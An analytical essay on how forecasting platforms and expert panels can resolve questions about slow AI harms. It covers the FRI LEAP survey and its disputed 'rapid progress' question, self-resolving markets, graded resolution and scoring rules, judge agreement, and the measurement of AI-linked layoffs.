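The committee has also had to choose between measures that disagreed. By mid-2003, GDP was well above its level before the 2001 recession, but employment had not begun to recover. The committee gave priority to GDP as the broadest measure and dated the end of the recession to November 2001. That choice was defensible, but a forecaster in 2001 had no written rule from which to predict it.

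Romer and Romer want to go further and define a recession as a rise in economic slack (idle workers and unused capacity) instead of a fall in activity. Suppose an economy that normally grows by 3% a year grows by only 0.5%. Activity hasn't fallen, so this isn't a recession under the present definition, but it might be under theirs. If the NBER adopted the change while a forecasting question was open, the judges would be answering a different question from the one forecasters had read.

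A panel judging AI harms would have less guidance than the committee has. Economists can compare each downturn with many earlier ones, and they broadly agree on what a typical recession looks like. Nobody has seen a modern government lose control of its budget to AI, so the first panel to rule on such a case would also have to set the standard for judging it.

### AI experts predicting AI experts

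FRI uses panel judgement in its largest survey of AI forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, LEAP has regularly collected forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts.

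Most LEAP questions are resolved with ordinary data, such as a benchmark score or a statistic on electricity use, but one about the general speed of AI progress will be resolved by asking the panel. It describes three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a skilled person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate one falls between them. Forecasters predict what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to what happened. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

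Parts of a scenario can come true years apart, so the judges will have to weigh one part against another. The set of scenarios also limits what voters can express. Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum user, objected that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers. Somebody who expected almost no progress would still have to choose it. FRI's researchers replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and mentioned that other people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If people disagree that much about the present, a panel in 2030 may well disagree about the previous five years.

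LEAP also asks what level AI will reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". No official statistic could place AI on this scale, so the answer has to be a judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest forecasts, from April and May 2026.

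| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | About 30% | About 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are real changes of opinion, but the way judges apply the scale could change by much more by 2040. People who have lived with a technology for 15 years may find it less impressive than they would have in 2025. If the 2040 judges were stricter by a fifth of a level, that would cancel the experts' increase.

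### Is it 23% or 36%?

When FRI first published the 2030 results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard suspected this was wrong, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked out why in a post the following month.

Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress but doesn't fully trust the panel. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid". The chance of that verdict is then

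0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361.

An expert who believes 23% should therefore forecast 36%, and more than two-fifths of that number comes from cases in which the panel is wrong. Even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid" and has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the expert should forecast 28%, because the outcome is unlikely and false alarms therefore outnumber the real cases that the panel misses.

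That calculation is about the whole panel's verdict, whereas LEAP had asked for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". Suppose the expert is sure that 90 of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 if it isn't. The chance that a majority chooses "rapid" is then 23%, the same as the chance that progress is rapid. But the expected share of votes for "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

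Even the expected share is the right answer only under some scoring rules. If the score depends on the squared error, the expert should report the average, 36%. If it depends on the absolute error, the expert should report the median, 20%, which is lower because a low vote is more likely than a high one. According to titotal, LEAP used squared error, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it, and FRI's own report had described the question in two ways, neither of which matched the wording.

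The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the report, which now gives the result as the average expert's prediction that 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But nobody can tell how many respondents answered the question as written and how many just gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the corrected wording may still misdescribe the numbers. The ambiguity matters beyond this result because FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses AI progress scenarios as conditions for other forecasts.

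FRI argued that a question about what the panel will say can be scored in 2030, whereas people could argue endlessly about whether progress "was rapid". Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that asking people to predict others' verdicts is useful when a judge is stubborn. If Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of what his peers will say is still informative, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this.

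The argument about Bob is only half convincing. As titotal points out, two people with very different views of AI might both forecast a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict. One might think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to judge it correctly, while the other might expect the panel to answer at random. It would be better to do as titotal proposes and ask people directly for their probability of rapid progress, then add a question about the panel's most common answer or about how the panel would vote in each scenario. The direct question shows what people believe about progress. Only the added question can be scored, and it shows how far they trust the panel.

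FRI's 2026 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoids one of these confusions by asking about a majority. It asks for the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median year if it happens at all. Because that year assumes agreement happens, someone who gave both answers would see only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The panel may also have to last until the end of the century, so the answer will probably depend heavily on who replaces today's members.

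### Paying forecasters without waiting for a verdict

If a panel votes in 2040, forecasters can't be rewarded before then. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to pay forecasters without ever learning the outcome. Karger also defended the LEAP question.

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some private information and reports a probability. After every report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, because the last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and so should know the most. Earlier forecasters earn money for moving the estimate towards it. If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is proportional to

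r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

Suppose someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. The formula gives +0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and −0.17 if it is 40%.

Forecasters can influence the person who will determine their pay. They also have a reason to exaggerate, because the underlying score is better when two forecasts are confident and roughly agree than when they are uncertain and agree exactly. A forecast of 80% measured against a final 90% scores −0.36, while 50% against 50% scores −0.69. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having other people forecast after each forecaster who is paid by score. If enough of them have independent information, one exaggerated report barely affects the final forecast. The last few forecasters have too few people after them for this to work, so they get a flat fee.

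The last few forecasters, who get the flat fee, may be a large group. The proof includes a worst-case bound on the gap between a forecaster's belief and what they expect the final report to be. Suppose every possible piece of private information has at least a 10% chance of turning up, whether the true answer is yes or no. If the information is only weakly informative (δ = 0.1 in the paper), guaranteeing a gap of less than one percentage point takes 52 later forecasters. If it is much more informative (δ = 0.3), 16 are enough. In the first case, if the market had a 5% chance of closing after each report, any given forecaster would have a 93% chance of getting the flat fee. Lowering that to 50% would take a market with about 75 forecasts on average.

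The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the forecasters. They must be fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and know this about one another. Their private information must also be independent given the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues note that theorists make nearly the same assumptions for ordinary prediction markets, but an ordinary market has an outcome to correct it when those assumptions fail. FRI's two camps began with very different views of AI risk, and most forecasters read much of the same news. If a misleading report persuades all of them, the final forecaster will be misled too, and everyone will be paid for agreeing.

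Even under these assumptions, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is. Forecasters could instead all repeat the first number. Nobody would then improve on anybody else, so the formula would pay them nothing, which gives them a reason not to do this.

Manipulation is a harder problem. If 15 of 100 forecasters want to push the number up, and each forecaster is equally likely to be last, there is a 15% chance that one of them sets the standard for everyone else's pay. That person gets the flat fee and so loses nothing by lying. This is still better than settling an ordinary market at its own closing price, which a rich trader could move by trading heavily at the end. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market of that sort a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes how researchers ran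 a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market turned out to be right on 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle it, so its success is weak evidence about markets in which everyone knows that no outcome is coming.

A more basic limitation for slow harms is that a self-resolving market can only pool what people know when it closes. If it closes in 2027, its last forecaster will have read more forecasts than the first but will not have seen 2040. A panel that votes in 2040 will have lived through the change it is judging, which is worth a long wait if the question is whether the harm happened. The market is better suited to collecting opinions now, perhaps alongside a panel that will vote later.

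### Protecting the verdict

The best protection against changing standards is to test the judges on fixed cases. When the budget question opens, the platform could give its judges ten invented governments and ask whether each had lost control. In 2033 the panel would judge the same ten before it saw the real evidence. If the first panel had found a loss of control in five cases and the 2033 panel found it in only two, the standard would have become much more lenient. The criteria could require the platform to annul the question if the panels disagreed on more than two cases. The old cases may not reflect the AI systems of 2033, so the check would detect a change in the judges more reliably than a change in what they have to judge. Romer and Romer suggest running a statistical model alongside the committee, which would be a useful addition. They don't think a model should replace judgement,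 but the panel could try to explain any surprising gap between the model's result and its own.

Fixed cases do nothing about mistakes that all the judges share. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the evidence file misleads all of them, and that otherwise each is right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise it above that.

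Choosing judges from different professions may help less than hoped. Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists rarely differed by a statistically significant amount. It would probably help more to vary the evidence, for example by having two rival teams prepare separate files, and to collect written votes before the judges talk to one another. The NBER committee publishes its criteria but, as PolitiFact notes, deliberates in private. Private discussion protects judges from pressure, but a new panel should also publish its reasons so that outsiders can spot mistakes the judges share.

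Judges who are also forecasters have a stake in the answer. LEAP's panelists do both, but the panel is large enough that each of them has little temptation to vote for their own forecast. On a panel of 339, one vote changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 11 on a panel of nine. A smaller panel could split its members at random into two halves and score each half's forecasts against the other half's votes, so that nobody's vote affected their own score. This wouldn't help if most of the panel had publicly predicted slow progress for five years and would be embarrassed by a "rapid" verdict. In that case, the platform would have to recruit judges who had never made a forecast on the subject, even if some of them knew less about AI.

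## Settling a question at a degree between no and yes

The judges on the budget panel must decide whether ministers could have moved 5% of spending between departments. If ministers could have moved only 4%, the judges must vote as if they could have moved nothing. Graded resolution would settle the question at a value between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), so that a partial loss of control counts as a partial loss. The Brier score can be calculated with an outcome of 0.5, but it is hard to know what that 0.5 means.

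### How platforms use fractions now

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that anyone can write, comes closest to real grading. The person who creates a question normally settles it, and can choose any percentage if the outcome lies between yes and no. Manifold's FAQ recommends a full yes or no unless the creator has a good reason to do otherwise. In an example from *Market details*, an older page of Manifold's documentation, a question settles at 30%, so 100 Yes shares pay 30 units of play money and 100 No shares pay 70. Someone who had bought the Yes shares for 20 would make a profit of 10, even though the answer was mostly no. Traders gain by buying Yes whenever the price is below the percentage they expect the question to settle at, so the price tends towards that percentage.

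Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a much cruder option, which is to split the payout evenly between Yes and No. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone can dispute it by posting the same amount. After two disputes, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, voters can choose "Unknown/50-50" in the rare case that neither answer applies, and every share then pays $0.50. The Polymarket Guide also lists a custom answer, which voters rarely use. A trader who spent $100 on 1,000 Yes shares at $0.10 each would receive $500 from an even split, so people who hold cheap shares have a good reason to argue that neither answer applies.

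Kalshi, a federally regulated US betting exchange, can settle an unresolvable question at the last traded price, as DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains. It did so for a question about whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced, but Kalshi's rules didn't count dancing alone as a performance, and it was unclear whether she was singing. Kalshi paid $0.26 for each Yes share and $0.74 for each No share, as Cohen (2026) reports in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo was ambiguous*. Polymarket settled a similar question as a full Yes, which some of its traders disputed.

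The 0.26 was the traders' last estimate of how Kalshi would rule, not a measure of how much Cardi B performed. If a tournament scored forecasters against that number, anyone who had copied the crowd would get a perfect Brier score. One Yes holder complained about the compromise to the federal regulator and asked for $3,700. In *It's Not on the House*, the law firm Steptoe advises exchanges to define key terms, test them on awkward cases before trading starts, and limit their own discretion to settle at a price.

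Metaculus doesn't resolve yes/no questions to fractions, but it offers numeric questions, which resolve to the published value. If the value falls outside the question's range, the question resolves only as above or below that range. A question about the share of benefit decisions issued without human review should therefore run from 0% to 100%. If it stopped at 50%, it would resolve the same way for an agency at 55% and one at 95%.

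An unknown outcome is different from a partial one. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some did, probably more than 100, but nobody could establish the number, so the question resolved Ambiguous. Resolving it at 0.5 would have been meaningless because either at least 100 troops had entered or fewer had.

Paying traders a fraction can still make sense when the answer is unknown. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user would handle a creator's disappearance by settling the question at a fair estimate of the chance that the creator would have said yes. This could be the market price before anyone knew the creator had gone, and a panel of moderators could correct it. That seems fairer than cancelling every bet. But if a record mixes such estimates with real grades, readers can't tell from it how much harm occurred.

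### Why 50% can mean two things

Even when a fraction does measure the degree of harm, it creates a problem for forecasters. Let y be the final grade, p the forecast, and m the average grade that the forecaster expects. The expected squared error is

E[(p − y)²] = (p − m)² + the variance of y.

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best report is p = m. The logarithmic score leads to the same answer if it gives each side its share of the outcome:

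y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p).

A higher score is better here. Replacing y with m gives the expected score, whose slope is m/p − (1 − m)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = m. Both rules are still proper in that they reward an honest report, but the honest report is now an expected grade rather than the probability of an event.

Suppose three people forecast how much control over the budget ministers will lose. Ana is certain they will lose half. Ben thinks they will lose all or none, with an even chance of each. Chloe thinks every degree of loss is equally likely. All three should report 50%. If the question is graded 0.5, they all get a Brier score of 0, and if it is graded 0 or 1, they all get 0.25. But a government that believed Ana would prepare for a weakened finance ministry, while one that believed Ben would want protection against a complete loss of control.

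As in self-resolving markets, a forecast of 0.5 on a question that resolves at 0.5 gets a logarithmic score of only −0.69, so forecasters who answered many questions with outcomes near 0.5 would look worse than they were. Subtracting the best possible score for each outcome fixes this without changing anyone's incentives.

Careless use of software could do more damage. The yes/no formula in scoringrules is −log|p + y − 1|, where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, and it works when y is 0 or 1. If someone enters y = 0.5, a forecast of 50% matches the outcome exactly but gets an infinite penalty, because the formula gives −log 0.

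### A ladder of yes/no questions

One way to separate Ana from Ben is to ask several yes/no questions about the same outcome, each with a higher threshold than the last. The budget question could use these levels.

| Level | Grade | Most spending that ministers could have moved between departments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% or more |
| 1 | 0.25 | At least 3% but less than 5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | At least 1% but less than 3% |
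| 3 | 0.75 | Something, but less than 1% |
| 4 | 1 | Nothing |

Forecasters then give a probability for each level of loss of control. In this version, Ana is certain of level 2, Ben is split between levels 0 and 4, and Chloe gives each of the five levels a 20% chance.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or higher | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Level 2 or higher | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Level 3 or higher | 0% | 50% | 40% |
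| Level 4 | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| **Average of the four forecasts** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Average Brier score if the result is level 2** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Average Brier score if the result is level 4** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The average of each column is the 50% that a single graded question would have produced, so the ladder keeps that information. It also shows that Ben gives a 50% chance to a complete loss of control and Ana gives it none. Ana rightly scores best if the loss is partial and worst if it is total.

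A multiple-choice question with five options would also separate them, but the usual scores for such questions ignore the order of the options. If the result were level 4, a forecaster who had been certain of level 3 would score no better than one who had been certain of level 0. The sum of the Brier scores on the ladder, which statisticians call the ranked probability score, is 1 for the first forecaster and 4 for the second.

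On Metaculus, a writer can build a ladder as a question group, which puts related questions on one page. Metaculus scores each question in the group separately and lets forecasters skip some of them. The combined forecasts can also be inconsistent. In principle, they could give "level 4" a higher probability than "level 3 or higher", even though the second includes the first. Where possible, a numeric question is better for a writer who needs every forecaster to cover the whole range.

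### Scoring the whole distribution

If the outcome is a number, such as the share of benefit decisions that no human reviewed, forecasters can spread their probability over every possible value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or lower. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 if it wasn't. For any one value of x, the squared difference between the two is the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the share will be 30% or lower. The integral adds up these scores over every possible threshold, and a lower total is better.

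In forecasting a share between 0 and 1, Ana puts all her probability on 0.5, Ben puts half of his on 0 and half on 1, and Chloe spreads hers evenly over the range.

| | CRPS if the share is 0.5 | CRPS if the share is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chloe | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Ana's and Ben's scores match their averages on the ladder, and Chloe's are close to hers. When a forecaster names a single value with certainty, as Ana does, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the result. It is therefore in the same units as the outcome, so anyone averaging scores across different questions has to rescale them first.

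Metaculus scores numeric questions differently, by taking the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual result. It first adds a small uniform density to the forecast to prevent extreme penalties. Both methods are proper, but the logarithmic one ignores how the forecast spread the rest of its probability. *Scoring rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with two forecasts of the goals in a football match.

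The same thing can happen on the budget scale. If two forecasters each give level 2 a 40% chance, but one puts 30% on each neighbouring level and the other puts 30% on each extreme, a result of level 2 gives them the same logarithmic score. Their ranked probability scores would be 0.18 and 0.36. Giving credit for near misses makes sense for slow harms because the grade itself may be wrong by a level.

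A sponsor can also give some thresholds more weight. For example, a sponsor who mainly fears a complete loss of control could count the last step of the ladder three times. If the sponsor fixes the weights before the question opens, honest forecasts remain the best strategy, because each step has its own proper score.

### Writing the levels

The budget panel's judgement, unlike an official statistic, needs a grading scale. Each level needs an anchor, a description of what a judge must find before choosing it. The budget scale uses shares of spending because "moderate loss of control" would be as vague as asking the panel whether ministers had "lost control".

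The anchors should vary along only one dimension. If level 1 described how much money ministers could move and level 2 described whether they understood the budget, a judge couldn't place ministers who could move all the money but didn't understand the budget. It would be better to give understanding its own scale. The levels also have to cover every case without overlapping. The rules should name the budget year so that judges don't grade 2032 on what happened in 2033.

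The number of levels should depend on how finely the evidence lets judges distinguish between cases. Asking nine people whether ministers could have moved 2.3% or 2.4% of spending would produce false precision. The grades attached to the levels are a separate choice, and equal steps of 0.25 imply that falling from 5% to 4% matters as much as losing the last fraction of a percent, which many people would dispute. A ladder doesn't need these grades, but averaging its scores still gives each step equal weight.

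### Checking that two graders agree

Before the question opens, two people should grade the same invented cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they grade 40 governments and choose the same level for 28 of them, or 70%. That sounds respectable, but some agreement would occur by chance. If each grader puts 60% of the cases at level 0 and 10% at each of the others, two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of the time. A common statistic called kappa corrects for this:

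kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50.

The graders' agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The size of their disagreements matters too. If the other 12 cases are all one level apart, the average difference between their grades is 0.075. If six are one level apart and six are at opposite ends of the scale, the average is about 0.19, even though the graders agree on 70% of cases in both situations. Weighted versions of kappa account for the size of disagreements.

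When graders keep confusing two neighbouring levels, the writer should sharpen the anchors or merge the levels, then test the new scale on fresh cases. By then the graders have discussed the old cases and may agree on them only because they remember the answers. Comparing the graders' average grades also helps, because if one grader is consistently a level harsher, the forecast would depend on who grades the question.

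### Who sets the fraction?

Manifold leaves the choice to the question's creator, who can settle it quickly but has no fixed scale to follow. If the creator doesn't respond and the criteria are unclear, Manifold's guidance is that three moderators must all agree on one interpretation or cancel the question. A committee of Kalshi's board can make binding decisions. In March 2026, Kalshi also moved to let that committee set a fair value for some contracts whose subject has died, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people named in advance in the criteria.

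Named judges with a published scale are the best choice for a slow harm, but they need a rule for combining their grades. If five of nine judges choose level 0 and four choose level 4, the average is 0.44, which describes a partial loss of control that none of them found. The average here measures disagreement, like the share of LEAP panelists who choose a scenario. The median is level 0, which five judges chose. Using the median also gives judges less reason to exaggerate, because a judge whose grade is above the median can't raise it by choosing a higher level. But the median would hide the split, so the platform should publish all nine grades beside it.

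### Is grading worth it?

The best argument for grading is that small disagreements between judges have small effects on scores, so people have little reason to fight over them. Suppose a forecaster says 80% and the judges can't decide between levels 2 and 3. If a yes/no question had its threshold between those levels, the forecaster's Brier score would be 0.64 or 0.04, depending on which level the judges chose. If the levels were instead graded 0.50 and 0.75, the score would be 0.09 or 0.0025.

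All-or-nothing questions can lead to large disputes. In June 2026, traders on Polymarket argued over whether an agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". Trading on the questions came to nearly $354 million (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). Separate levels for a ceasefire, a signed agreement and a ratified treaty would have settled part of the dispute immediately. Traders could still have argued about which level the agreement had reached, but less money would have depended on the answer.

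Grading outcomes by degree also keeps information that a single threshold discards. Metaculus may annul a question when a partial harm occurs that the criteria didn't anticipate. This can bias the record of resolved questions if the questions left out are the ones where partial harms occurred.

The main danger is that judges will try to avoid trouble by grading toward the middle of the scale. Suppose they grade every complete loss of control at 0.8 and every case without a loss at 0.2. A forecaster who is 90% sure of a complete loss should then report 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% would have a Brier score of 0.09 on each question instead of 0.25. Including obvious cases in the test of the judges would help to catch this, because a judge who won't give a 0 or a 1 to an invented government probably won't give one to a real one.

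Resolving questions to a single fraction also makes it harder to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When questions resolve Yes or No, about seven in ten forecasts of 70% should resolve Yes. With fractions, ten partial harms graded 0.7 would pass the same test as seven complete harms and three cases of no harm, so a forecaster who mistook one pattern for the other could still look well calibrated. Vague forecasts also become easier to defend, since someone who said 60% can present almost any middling grade as a success.

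These objections are much weaker against a ladder, because each step is still a claim that either came true or didn't. Researchers can check whether losses reached level 3 about 30% of the time when forecasters gave it a 30% chance. But they shouldn't treat 25 budget questions with four steps each as 100 independent tests, since one mistaken belief about a country can skew all four forecasts for that country. Metaculus usually gives highly correlated questions less weight in a tournament, especially those in a group.

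## Settling questions about jobs lost to AI

Questions about job losses should be easier to settle than questions about lost control of a budget, because statistical offices have counted workers for decades and publish new figures every month. But those figures show only how many people have jobs, not how many would have had jobs without AI. The figures that cover AI come mostly from employers' explanations of their own layoffs.

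| Source | What it counts | Usual delay | Who could slant AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | People without a job who are looking for one | About a week after the month ends | Only those who interpret the figure, since the survey doesn't ask about AI |
| Participation rate | Adults who have a job or are looking for one | The same | The same |
| Occupational counts | Employees in each of 830 occupations | About a year | Employers have little motive to, though they choose the job titles |
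| Payroll records | Individual workers at a payroll company's clients | Weeks or months | The company controls access, and researchers decide which jobs AI could affect |
| Layoff announcements | Cuts that employers plan, with the reason they give | Days | Employers, in either direction |
| Compulsory reports | Layoffs that employers must report, with a question about AI | Depends on the law | Employers, who would probably understate it |

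### Low unemployment can hide lost jobs

Monthly employment figures are published quickly. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported November's results on 4 December. Unemployment had fallen to 4% even though employers had cut jobs. The two figures can diverge because they come from different surveys and because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

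Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 25 ÷ 625 = 4%. AI then replaces 60 workers. If all 60 look for new jobs, the rate rises to 85 ÷ 625 = 13.6%. If they all retire early or stop looking for work, it rises only to 25 ÷ 565 = 4.4%, although the town has lost a tenth of its jobs either way.

Some economists expect something closer to the second case. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Erik Hurst answered that technologies that replace workers have historically lowered labor force participation instead. James Stock also thought lower participation was more likely. Kenneth Judd expected some older workers to retire early and said unemployment was no guide to the long-run effects.

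The participation rate has the opposite problem. In the first case it stays at 62.5%, because the 60 people who lost their jobs are still looking for work. A better measure is the employment rate, the share of adults who have a job, which falls from 60% to 54% in both cases. Restricting it to people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of an ageing population and of people staying in education longer.

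Revisions to the monthly figures can also be large. The November report lowered the payroll figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), which was 13 times November's loss.

### When employers blame AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known count of announced layoffs. It counted 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, which brought the year's total to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of November's cuts, or 28%, and for 142,393 of the year's, or 21%, according to the Chinese business site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

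A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it cut jobs because AI made it more efficient, while a company that has replaced workers with AI may prefer to blame the economy, especially if it fears a strike or a hostile hearing in Congress. Nobody knows which motive is stronger, and the balance could change with the public mood. The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI could therefore rise or fall without any change in AI's effect on jobs.

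Even an honest employer may not know what to report. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that AI was taking the money for people's roles whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. If a company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for computer chips, AI has in one sense caused the job losses, but it isn't doing the work those people did. A question writer has to decide whether these cases count. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour data company, that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes. That would make a reasonable resolution criterion, since a judge could check whether the layoff announcement named any such work.

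The monthly count is erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and almost 21,000 in November. AI can't have improved enough in a month to explain the 16-fold rise from October to November. Some of the new cuts are also years away, such as Procter & Gamble's plan, announced in November, to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, where earlier it had been mostly technology firms. AI may be replacing workers in more industries, or more employers may be using it to explain layoffs.

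Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023 was 214,218 at the end of November, which works out to 193,226 at the end of October once November's layoffs are subtracted. A question on whether AI layoffs had passed 200,000 by the end of October would therefore have resolved Yes on Goldman's count and No on Challenger's. Challenger's is probably the safer source because, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, Goldman hasn't shown how it counts.

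### A very small share of layoffs

American employers lay off or dismiss many people in ordinary times. The official figure for September was 1.6 million, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), and Carter's *Job Market* (2026) gives 1.567 million for October. Goldman counted about 1,200 AI layoffs in October, or roughly one in 1,300 of that month's total.

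October was unusually quiet, so the average is a fairer measure. Goldman's count of 208,000 AI layoffs over 42 months comes to about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the usual monthly total for all job losses. Americans lose 208,000 jobs every four days. AI layoffs in May, the record month, were about 2.4% of a typical month's total. The comparison is rough because the official figure includes people dismissed for misconduct and the AI count includes cuts that haven't happened yet, but no reasonable adjustment for these differences would make AI's average share large.

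The count leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that nobody advertises and teams that shrink as people leave, so it doesn't prove that AI's effect on jobs is small. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the average of the announced cuts. Goldman also estimates that employment in construction connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. A question about AI's net effect on employment could therefore resolve as a gain if it counted these construction jobs, though many of them will end when the buildings are finished.

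Governments could require employers to report AI layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed, and in the first months none reported that it had. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI. This would fill the largest gap in the announcements, but employers would still decide what AI had caused, and they would have more reason to deny its role when reporting to a regulator.

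### The Metaculus tournament

The most ambitious attempt to forecast AI's effect on jobs is Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026), which publishes the results of a tournament with 93 questions about American work. These were its forecasts on 5 December 2026 for the change in total employment since 2025.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0% | −0.94% | −2.24% |
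| Middle half of the combined forecast | −2.31% to +1.82% | −6.18% to +3.19% | −11.34% to +4.54% |
| Number of forecasters | 46 | 42 | 61 |
| Median if GDP grows | Not asked | −0.41% | −1.18% |
| Median if AI benchmark scores stagnate | Not asked | +0.86% | +0.69% |

About 160 million Americans have jobs, so a 2.24% fall would be roughly 3.6 million jobs. The second row matters more for anyone worried about harm, because it shows a one-in-four chance that employment will fall by more than 11%. It also shows a one-in-four chance that employment will rise by more than 4.5%. The median for 2035 has varied; it was −2.02% in June, and the Hub's front page has also shown it at −4%.

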